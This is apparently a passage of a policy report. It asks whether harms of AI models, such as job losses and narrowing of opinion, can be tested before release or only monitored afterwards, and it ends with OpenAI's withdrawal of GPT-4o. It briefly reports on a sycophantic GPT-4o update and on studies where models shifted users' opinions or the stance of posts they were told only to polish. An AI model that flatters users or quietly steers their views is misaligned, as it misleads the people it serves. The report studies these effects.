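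Trials work best for manipulation and sycophancy, because both can change a decision within one conversation and researchers can measure the change the same day, though they need follow-ups to learn how long it lasts. Trials work less well for emotional dependence. A month-long trial could catch a model that makes people withdraw quickly, but the developer would have to keep following the participants after release to detect slower effects. Trials are a poor fit for rare injuries, which would take far too many participants to detect, and for job losses, which depend on employers rather than participants.

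## Whether monitoring can detect job losses caused by AI

Job losses are the standard example of a harm to leave to monitoring, since trials with volunteers can't measure them. Researchers also have far more data on job losses than on flattery or loneliness, including payroll records, national surveys and unemployment claims. Economists have searched these data for AI's effects since ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and they still disagree about how many jobs AI has eliminated, if any.

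### Why the model doesn't settle the outcome

Suppose a law firm writes 1,000 contracts a year at ten hours each, or 10,000 hours of work. A new model cuts the time to six hours per contract. If clients want the same number of contracts, the firm needs 6,000 hours, or 40% less work. If it lowers its prices and clients order 2,000 contracts, it needs 12,000 hours, or 20% more. The model and its test scores are the same in both cases.

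Privacy rules and legal liability also slow AI adoption in law, finance and medicine, according to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*. The article's example is radiology, where AI can already outperform doctors but radiologists are busier and better paid than ever.

If one developer held back a model to protect junior lawyers, law firms could buy a similar one from a competitor, so holding it back would probably save few jobs. With similar models available, nobody could say afterward which company's model had caused a given lawyer to lose her job. Monitoring can realistically show, at most, that AI in general caused a change.

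### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best-known evidence of such a change comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), an updated version of a paper first published in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, a company that runs payrolls for other firms. The main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month.

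They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could help with or do. They then compare people of the same age in more and less exposed jobs. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed jobs had grown at the same rate as in the others, it would have reached 1.10 times its starting level instead of 0.89:

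1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 19%

Employment of young people in jobs exposed to AI was 19% below where it would otherwise have been. The shortfall was 15% in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the sample rose by 6%.

Rising interest rates are an obvious alternative explanation because they began in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested this and several other explanations by comparing the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with the least exposed fifth, in firms with records going back to 2018. The table shows how much worse employment growth was for young people in the most exposed jobs.

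| Adjustment | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 |
| Interest rates, remote-work adverts and degrees together | 8.0 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the gap. Leaving out technology firms or computer jobs also changes it little, so the end of the technology industry's hiring boom can't easily explain it. But adjusting for education halves the gap, and with all three adjustments (last row) it is no longer statistically significant.

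The education result is hard to interpret. If the pandemic left graduates with weaker skills, employers may have hired fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI, and the smaller figure, which adjusts for education, is closer to the truth. But AI may also hurt graduates because language models are good at the kind of knowledge people learn from textbooks. In that case, adjusting for education removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the two figures as the ends of a range. More months of the same data wouldn't necessarily narrow that range.

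The pandemic also makes the decline in exposed jobs harder to attribute to AI, because these jobs did unusually well in 2020 and some later decline was likely anyway. The researchers calculate that the most exposed jobs gained about 13 points on the least exposed by mid-2020 and have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took the most exposed jobs below their earlier relative position. The fall continued for more than three years after the gain had disappeared.

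The gap between the most and least exposed jobs is also much smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, it was 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, and could have been zero, compared with 13.2 points in the ADP payroll sample. The firms in that sample are larger than typical American firms and have more workers in exposed occupations.

The researchers' strongest evidence for AI's role comes from how people use it. The Anthropic Economic Index, published by Anthropic, tracks which work tasks people bring to Claude and whether Claude does the task for them or helps them do it. Young people's employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly did the task, but didn't fall in the same way where Claude mostly helped. Higher interest rates or a shift to remote work wouldn't obviously produce that pattern. The researchers still call their results descriptive and don't claim to have shown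 that AI caused the decline. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some jobs, but the size of the national effect is very uncertain.

### Studies that find little or nothing

The Budget Lab at Yale looked for disruption across the whole economy by measuring how quickly the mix of occupations changed in the first 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. It compared this with similar periods after the arrival of computers and the internet. The mix changed slightly faster this time, but the faster change began before ChatGPT's launch. The shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and the share of unemployed people who came from exposed jobs didn't rise.

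These results are compatible with the payroll study. The Yale researchers say their method could miss a "small fire starting on the stove" but would detect a burning house. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the payroll sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups. Even if AI caused the whole shortfall, the missing jobs would be about:

10% × 57% × 19% ≈ 1% of all employment

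A 1% change in employment over three and a half years is hard to distinguish from ordinary economic fluctuations, though in an economy with 160 million workers it would be 1.6 million jobs.

A third approach is to compare employment with its past trend. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, did this in a November 2026 report. According to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026), the report extends the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in US white-collar employment and finds about 31.9 million jobs, compared with the 33.4 million the trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

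The shortfall of 1.5 million depends heavily on the predicted path of employment. It is about 4.5% of the predicted total, so if white-collar employment would have grown two-thirds of a percentage point more slowly each year since 2019 than predicted, even without AI, there would be no shortfall to explain. The report lists higher interest rates and the unwinding of pandemic-era hiring as other possible causes. The report also compares job adverts. In industries that use a lot of AI, the entry-level share of adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021, while in the broader economy it barely changed. This comparison is more informative about AI than the 1.5 million figure, because interest rates and the pandemic affected other industries too.

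Studies of recent graduates also disagree. The Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, thinks research linking degrees to jobs and pay strengthens the case that AI played a part, but doesn't rule out the correction in technology hiring as a cause. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't counted as unemployed didn't change the result.

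Both results could be right. A computer science graduate who takes a job in a café has lower earnings but isn't unemployed, and an effect confined to a few degrees may disappear in an average over all graduates. The choice of data also matters. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that the national survey used in many of these studies is much smaller than ADP's records, which makes it hard to examine narrow age groups by exposure. The same review describes a study of job adverts in which demand for exposed occupations began falling in 2022, so later declines shouldn't all be attributed to ChatGPT.

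Researchers don't agree on whether to look at jobs or pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, used Anthropic's data to compare 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found 6.7% lower real wage growth in the occupations with most AI use and no detectable effect on employment. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found a fall in young people's employment with little difference in base pay. Their pay data leave out bonuses, commissions and overtime, and the Apollo paper doesn't focus on the young, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But a government would prepare for a different problem depending on which result it relied on.

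### The people nobody hired

A layoff happens on a particular date at a particular employer. The worker knows about it, may claim unemployment benefit, and may appear in a notice that the firm has to file. A decision not to hire leaves none of these records. Suppose a firm has 100 junior accountants and 25 leave every year for better jobs. If it replaces only 15, it has 90 a year later and has dismissed nobody. The ten people who would have filled the other vacancies don't know that they missed out. They may send out a few more applications, accept a worse job or stay at university.

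The payroll data fit this description. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that firms were hiring fewer young workers into exposed jobs, while young workers already in those jobs weren't leaving or losing them more often than before. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) similarly found that job-finding and job-switching rates fell more for workers with high exposure to AI than for others.

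Researchers can count layoffs directly, but to count missing hires they have to estimate how many people firms would have hired without AI. Most of the disagreements above are about that estimate. The payroll study bases it on young people in other occupations, and the Burning Glass report bases it on the years before the pandemic.

A tracker built on layoffs can therefore miss a fall in hiring. *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues, 2026) uses claims for unemployment benefit, which the state receives quickly and in large numbers. It shows no statewide surge in claims from exposed occupations up to May 2026. Claims did rise among exposed workers with degrees and in the San Francisco Bay Area, so the tracker can detect concentrated layoffs. But graduates looking for their first job, the group of most concern in the payroll study, usually haven't earned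 enough to claim benefit.

The definition of exposure also changes the tracker's totals. In September 2026, average monthly claims from highly exposed occupations were about 49,900 when the researchers measured exposure by what AI could do, and 65,300 when they measured it by what people used AI for.

### Work benchmarks as early warnings

Tests of AI on real work give much earlier signals than employment data. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% at first, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

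This is a huge change in what AI can do, and anyone who does such projects for a living has reason to take it seriously. It still doesn't show how many of them will lose work. Suppose a freelancer charges $500 for a project, an agent costs $10, and the client hires the freelancer whenever the agent fails. If checking the agent's work costs the client $100, trying the agent first costs on average:

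$10 + $100 + 0.587 × $500 ≈ $404

The client saves almost $100, and the freelancer loses four projects in ten. But if checking costs $250, the average cost rises to about $554, and it is cheaper for the client to hire the freelancer straight away. At a score of 2.5%, even the cheaper check would have cost the client more than it saved. As the score rises, AI can do more of the work, but each client's costs determine how much of that work moves from freelancers to AI. Clients may also order more projects if each one costs less, as with the law firm's contracts.

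Employment has so far changed much more slowly than the scores. Between July 2025 and June 2026, while agents were improving rapidly, the employment shortfall for young workers in the payroll study grew from 15% to 19%. The Yale researchers found little correlation between ratings of which jobs AI could affect and Anthropic's data on which tasks people used Claude for.

Usage data can make a warning from tests more precise. About half of the Claude chatbot use in the data available to the Yale researchers was for help with tasks, while 77% of the tasks that businesses ran through Anthropic's programming interface were for automation. If a model does well on bookkeeping tests and businesses then connect it directly to their accounts, its developer has more reason to worry about bookkeepers' jobs than it would from the tests alone.

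Pre-release tests could also help attribute job losses to AI, which would be more valuable than forecasting them. Before release, a developer could publish a list of the occupations whose tasks its new model can do but earlier models couldn't. Statisticians could then record hiring in those occupations as a baseline. If hiring later fell in the listed occupations but held up in similar ones, interest rates would be a less plausible explanation, because they would probably affect both groups. The method would be imperfect, since employers could read the list and stop hiring in anticipation, but it would take little extra work because developers already run many of the tests.

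In a 2023 commentary for Brookings, two contributors to the Partnership on AI's guidelines on sharing the benefits of AI complained that companies and standard-setters were leaving risks to jobs out of their impact assessments. The guidelines include a Job Impact Assessment, which looks for signs that a particular system will help or harm workers. The assessment makes most sense for an employer or application developer, who knows much more than the developer of a general model about which jobs the system is meant to change.

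### What companies and governments collect

The Anthropic Economic Index is the most detailed public source on how people use AI at work, with releases in March and September 2025 and January and April 2026. It covers only Anthropic's customers, who use Claude heavily for programming. When the Yale researchers wrote, OpenAI had shared only summary figures, and the researchers asked OpenAI, Google and Microsoft to publish more. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a monthly employment dashboard based on ADP's records, broken down by workers' age and exposure to AI. None of these sources links a particular firm's use of AI to that firm's hiring. Such data would help most with attribution, but they still wouldn't settle whether AI caused the job losses, because firms that adopt AI differ from firms that don't.

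Governments have mostly focused on layoffs. Their usual tool is the WARN notice, which US employers must file before a mass layoff. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reviews the new requirements in three states and a federal proposal. *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) describes a broader bill.

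| Measure | What employers must report | Status |
|---|---|---|
| New York WARN form | Whether a mass layoff is related to AI | In use since 2025 |
| Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | Whether job cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| California SB 951 | Whether AI or automation caused a mass layoff, relocation or termination | Signed in September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
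| New York AI Labor Information Act | How AI affects private employers' workforce and practices | Awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |
| Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | AI-related layoffs, by companies and federal agencies | Before Congress |

In the first year after New York changed its form, no employer filed a notice that cited AI. Yet the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas counted 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 for which employers gave AI as the reason, up from 54,694 in the same period of 2025. The two counts cover different places and kinds of announcement, but the contrast suggests that employers say different things about AI to different audiences. A company might mention AI to investors to sound modern, or leave it off a government form to avoid trouble. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer, told Giella that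 "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox" without clear guidance on what counts.

California will go further by publishing a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology and studying AI's effect on hiring. However, Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the new law leaves the existing size thresholds and penalties unchanged, so smaller layoffs will still go unreported. A firm that stops recruiting also has nothing to report. The federal bill would miss such firms too if it counts only layoffs, although Sara Jacobs, who co-leads the House version, says it will also provide data on hiring. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) describes a bipartisan pair of senators pressing for better figures.

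### How long the evidence takes and who can use it

The ADP data are available quickly by the standards of economics, and figures for June 2026 were public in August. The American Community Survey covers the country much better, but its latest data for the same comparison were from 2024. A quarterly summary of California's new notices can't appear before the second half of 2027.

Working out the cause takes longer than collecting the data. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors first reported the gap in August 2025, almost three years after ChatGPT came out, and a year later they still couldn't say how much of it AI had caused. Even a perfect answer would come too late to affect the release of the model that caused it.

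The people who could use such an answer are mostly in government, and they can take some measures without knowing whether AI caused the job losses. Unemployment benefit, for example, supports a laid-off accountant whether she lost her job because of AI, interest rates or bad management. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) describes an October 2026 proposal by Senate Democrats to let benefits last 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. Statisticians already measure the unemployment rate every month, so the extension could begin without agreement on why unemployment rose.

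Making AI companies pay for job losses is harder to justify without some evidence that AI caused them. Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026) would tax large technology companies to fund retraining and a stronger safety net. A legislator could support it on the available evidence because a broad tax, unlike a charge based on each company's share of the damage, doesn't require anyone to trace lost jobs to particular models.

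A trigger based on unemployment can also miss job losses. The payroll study's missing jobs amount to about 1% of employment, so even if everyone affected were out of work and looking for a job, the unemployment rate would rise by only about one percentage point. Many of them are probably studying or working elsewhere for less money. Extra weeks of benefits might therefore never start for the young people who seem to have lost the most so far. A government that wanted to help them would need a trigger based on hiring.

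## Whether loss of diversity in opinion can be tested before release

A test before release can measure how similar a model's answers are, which is a large part of what might make people's opinions more alike. Researchers usually leave this loss of diversity to monitoring after release because, like job losses, it can come from good answers.

Suppose a teacher asks a class whether their town should ban cars from its centre. One chatbot may recommend a gradual ban to every pupil who asks it. Chatbots from several companies may all recommend it, so pupils who use different ones still get the same advice. The pupils themselves may also come to favour a gradual ban, including some who would otherwise have argued for something else. A lab can measure repetition within one model and similarity between models just by collecting answers, but it has to study people to measure whether their opinions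 converge.

### How alike the answers are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models, 50 times each. Software converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then scored how similar pairs of answers were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a social media page.

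These scores are hard to interpret without a comparison, and the only one Jiang and colleagues give is the score for answers to unrelated requests, which is 0.1 to 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two answers to the same question share a subject and much of their vocabulary. From the original study's answers, they picked pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs still had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The fairer comparison therefore still shows some repetition, but much less than the first one suggested.

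Neither study measured how varied people's answers would be. About 80% of the metaphors for time that Schaeffer and colleagues collected from 15 newer models used a river. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a group of people might mostly use one too. The team tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but set them aside because it suspected AI had written most of them. Researchers who want a human baseline may need to collect it soon, or use text from before 2022.

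Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, build a pre-release test around such a baseline. They take the average similarity between two people's answers to a task, κ_H, and between two of the model's answers, κ_A, and calculate:

ρ = (1 − κ_A) / (1 − κ_H)

A score of 1 or more means that the model's answers are at least as varied as people's. For one task, 95 people wrote slogans for a new smartphone. The published results imply a similarity of about 0.60 for people's slogans and 0.93 for GPT-5.4's, so:

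ρ = (1 − 0.93) / (1 − 0.60) ≈ 0.18

The three models tested scored below 1 on all three tasks, which included short stories and unusual uses for everyday objects. Fifty answers per task gave a stable estimate, so the test takes little work once someone has the human answers.

However, the score depends heavily on what counts as similar. On the everyday objects, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.31 when the researchers measured overall similarity, but 0.72 when they counted only whether two answers named the same use. The score also depends on the model's instructions. When Azad and Baten told GPT-5.4 to answer as people with various personalities, its score for slogans rose from 0.18 to 0.93. A developer can therefore reduce repetition before release, but it has to test the model with the instructions it will have when released.

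*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing diversity of opinion than a test of slogans does. It uses 195 debates from the *New York Times*, on questions such as whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, and compares the human contributors' main arguments with those of models from five developers. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. On cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping up basic hygiene but relaxing about the rest.

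The way the newspaper chose its contributors doesn't easily explain so large a gap. It invited them, and editors probably look for people who disagree, so a random group of readers might be less varied. Asking the models for varied essays raised the share of unique arguments to between 45% and 82%, depending on the model. Even then, a typical model produced only about half of the distinct human arguments. The five models together produced nearly all the arguments that several people had made, but only 68% of those that just one person had made.

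### Whether people follow the model

Similar answers make people more alike only if people use them. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story. Some could request one opening idea from GPT-4, some could request up to five, and the rest worked alone. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had help. Stories by writers with access to five ideas scored 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness, which included how publishable they seemed, than stories written without AI.

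The stories by writers with access to AI were also more alike, by about a tenth of the range of similarity scores among stories that people wrote alone. Each writer therefore had a good reason to accept help that made the stories less varied as a group.

It matters whether people's own thinking converges or they just paste in similar text. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but not with the older GPT-3. The parts people wrote themselves stayed as varied, so the convergence came mainly from the model's sentences.

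In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) found that a writing assistant changed people's opinions. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested sentences either favourable to social media or critical of it. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. On the full answer scale, the favourable assistant moved opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19 in the other direction. Most participants thought the suggestions were balanced.

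The assistants held their position more firmly than an ordinary model would. In early trials, GPT-3 tended to follow participants who argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added hidden instructions to prevent this. A model that agrees with each user doesn't pull everyone toward the same view, so sycophancy may partly protect diversity of opinion. Training a model to hold a firmer position could therefore reduce sycophancy but increase homogenization.

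### How a small pull narrows a population

A simple formula shows how effects like these could add up. Suppose opinions on some question have an average μ and a variance σ², which measures how spread out they are. A share a of people use a model whose position is m, and each of them moves a fraction w of the way toward it. If users start with the same mix of opinions as everyone else, the new variance is:

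a(1 − w)²σ² + (1 − a)σ² + a(1 − a)w²(m − μ)²

The first term covers the users, whose opinions are now closer together, and the second covers everyone else. The third is the gap that opens between the two groups if the model's position differs from the average. Suppose half the population uses the model, each user moves a tenth of the way, and the model sits exactly at the average. Then the variance is:

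0.5 × 0.81σ² + 0.5σ² = 0.905σ²

The variance falls by 9.5%, though no individual has moved far. Someone who started two standard deviations from the average is now 1.8 away.

A lab can estimate w and m before release by asking people for their opinion, letting them use the model, and asking again. People who start further from the model's position should move more. The lab would estimate w as the rate at which movement grows with distance, and m as the opinion at which people don't move. It would also need a comparison group that doesn't use the model, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Jakesch and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand, to avoid committing people to a view, so their results can't separate w from m. If their favourable assistant's position was two standard deviations above the average, a shift of 0.22 standard deviations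 implies a w of 0.11.

Asking the model for its opinion is a poor way to find m. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) told nine models from five families to improve people's social media posts on contested topics while preserving their meaning. The edits still tended to shift the posts' stance, for example toward gun control. These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. For example, the models expressed a favourable view of atheism but tended to edit posts against it.

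The lab can't measure a, the share of people who use the model, before release. With the same w and m as before, the variance falls by 1.9% if a tenth of people use the model and by 17.1% if nine-tenths do. The lab also can't tell how long the shift lasts. If users moved another tenth of the way every month and never moved back, the variance among them would fall by 92% in a year. If each shift faded within a week, little of the reduction would remain to be detected.

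The formula also ignores people's influence on one another, which Tsirtsis and colleagues include in their model of a social network. Each person keeps some attachment to their original opinion and otherwise follows what they read, after an AI has edited it. Suppose everyone has equal influence, gives their original opinion a weight of 0.2, and reads posts that the AI has moved a tenth of the way toward its position. In the long run, the average opinion moves this fraction of the way:

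(0.8 × 0.1) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.29

A pull of 10% on each post becomes 29% because people respond to edited posts and then write new ones, which the AI edits again. The 29% figure is for a case where the AI edits every post, as could happen on a platform with such a tool built in throughout.

### What has happened outside the lab

The field studies so far mostly measure wording, which can change without a change in opinion. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, a 2026 analysis of research papers, summarises a study by Sourati and colleagues of 880,000 texts, in which style became more uniform while the core content stayed the same. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) covers 1.4 million podcast episodes. For each word that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", the researchers estimated how often people would have said it if ChatGPT had not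 been released, using a combination of other words that had followed a similar trend before the release. They found that ChatGPT had a measurable influence on speech. Unscripted speech is useful evidence because the speakers aren't pasting in a model's text.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separates expression from ideas more clearly, using 61,565 programs submitted to contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. Many programs need an arbitrary starting number for their random choices, and programmers have long liked 42. By May 2026, 92% of the programs that set such a number used 42. The wording of the code also became more alike, but Burtch found no such change in how contestants approached the problems. He suggests that people converge on the choices they leave to the model and stay varied on those they make themselves. If so, diversity of opinion is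 more at risk when people ask a model what to think than when they ask it to tidy up an argument they already have.

Monitoring of this kind can also produce false findings. In August 2026, Fengming Liu reported that conservative users of two Reddit forums had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT came out, while progressive users hadn't. In November he withdrew the finding in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact*. His measure gave longer comments higher similarity scores, and conservatives' comments had been getting shorter until about the time of ChatGPT's release. Cutting the same 20,000 comments from 150 words to 10 changed the score by eight times the effect he had reported. When Liu compared comments of similar length across all six million, the difference between conservatives and progressives disappeared.

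The one change that survived was that left-wing and right-wing comments grew more similar between 2019 and 2022. A researcher with data only from 2022 to 2025 couldn't have known that this convergence was already complete when ChatGPT arrived.

Surveys could measure opinions directly. If opinions follow a bell curve, two surveys of about 3,150 people each would have an 80% chance of detecting a 9.5% fall in variance. For the same chance of detecting the 1.9% fall, each would need about 85,000 people. Detecting a fall would not show that AI caused it, but surveys of AI use can help with that. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock, 2026) reports that 63% to 70% of people trust the accuracy of AI-generated information at least somewhat on subjects such as elections, climate change and health. Researchers would still need to survey the same people repeatedly to see whether the opinions of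 those who start using AI become more alike.

### Why testing one model at a time can miss the harm

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions overall if everyone uses it. In its example, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or with an algorithm available to both.

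Here is a simple case with invented numbers. The pool contains one outstanding candidate. A recruiter spots her 60% of the time and the algorithm 80% of the time, and whoever misses her ranks her near the bottom. If both firms use their own recruiters, and the recruiters' mistakes are independent, the chance that one of the firms hires her is:

1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 84%

If both firms use the algorithm, the chance is only 80%, because if the algorithm misses her, both firms do. Yet each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both will choose it. A test of the algorithm alone would show that it beats a recruiter by 20 percentage points, but would not reveal the problem.

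Using models from different companies restores little independence if the models make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined multiple-choice answers from 71 models on one public leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, rather than the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. The team also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interviews when each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank them, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked them at random.

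Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If their errors are about equally large, someone who averages all three gets the benefit of this many independent forecasters:

3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77) ≈ 1.2

Similarity between models affects the average opinion more than the spread of opinions. Suppose everyone uses a model and moves a tenth of the way toward its opinion. If all the models agree, the variance falls by 19%. If half of people use a model one standard deviation above the average opinion and half use one equally far below, the variance still falls by 18%, and the average stays the same. If both models are one standard deviation above the average, the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that different families of models shifted posts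 in largely similar ways, which makes a shift in the average opinion more likely.

Some theorists think the danger is limited. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that a shared system can combine many independent estimates and do at least as well as separate systems. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one type of hiring market and concludes that the risk there isn't grave. High correlation between models therefore doesn't prove harm, though it is still worth measuring.

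### Who could run a test across developers

A developer can test part of this alone by sending the same questions to its new model and its competitors' public models, then checking whether the new model adds to the range of answers or repeats existing ones. It can't include its competitors' unreleased models. Outsiders can compare public models on a large scale, as Jiang and colleagues did with more than 70, but they usually get access to a new model only after its release.

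A government body that already examines new models before release would be better placed to test for this, because it could keep a secret set of questions, store each model's answers and compare every new model with the rest. It could also give more weight to the models with the most users, since agreement between two rarely used models hardly matters.

The results would be hard to use as a condition for release. If five models give the same answer, no single model is the cause, and a limit on similarity would penalize whichever company released its model last. That company could also pass by making its model's answers strange or wrong. A published comparison would avoid these problems, and developers could still use it to find the questions on which their models leave out views that many people hold.

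### When people converge on the truth

People can be better off when their opinions converge, as when a million people stop believing a false rumour because a chatbot explained the evidence. A test that measured only variety would count this as harm. The 2025 survey *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* describes an ambiguous case, Riedl and Bogert's study of 52,000 chess players who used AI to analyse their games. The players improved, but they also came to play similar openings.

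For questions with known answers, a lab can compare how far people move toward the model's answer when it is right and when it is wrong. People who move equally far in both cases are following the model, while those who move only when it is right are probably judging its reasons. A lab can also vary the model's position, as Jakesch and colleagues did. Their two assistants argued for opposite conclusions and shifted opinions by similar amounts, so they can't both have moved people toward the truth.

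Forecasts allow a similar check outside the lab, because the right answer eventually becomes known. Spiro studied 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's release. The crowd's forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but they also moved toward what later happened. After adjusting for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd moved 2.3% of the way toward the models, with an uncertainty range of −2.7% to 7.3%.

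This doesn't rule out a pull like the one in the earlier example, where half of people move a tenth of the way, so the average moves 5%. The forecasters in the study were also unusually skilled. The study used their first forecasts after the start of February 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out and before the models he tested existed.

Many political and moral questions have no answer that testers can look up. For these questions, testers can check whether the model leaves out arguments that informed people make, and ask experts on different sides whether those arguments are worth including. An argument's popularity is a poor substitute for the experts' judgement. Kim, Chang and colleagues found that automated judges of human preference favoured common arguments, so a developer that trained its model to score well with such judges could further narrow the range of arguments the model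 gives.

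## Whether harms found after release can be undone

Leaving a harm to monitoring makes sense only if someone can still act on it once monitoring finds it. The developer has to be able and willing to change or withdraw the model. Even then, people may go on suffering from what the model has already done.

### Withdrawing a model that people depend on

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it for everyone within days. OpenAI did this when it rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, though removing GPT-4o altogether took much longer.

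On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. Protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examined 1,482 English posts from that week with the hashtag #keep4o. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, such as seeing it as a friend or companion, and about 13% described work that depended on it. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users had needed more time to move their work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth.

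OpenAI then tried a partial withdrawal. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whichever model the user had chosen, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 190 days after first removing it. This time it gave two weeks' notice, and it had already made the newer models warmer.

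OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be several hundred thousand people, since ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they were also retiring the model because they had found its potential for harm difficult to contain and preferred to move people to safer models.

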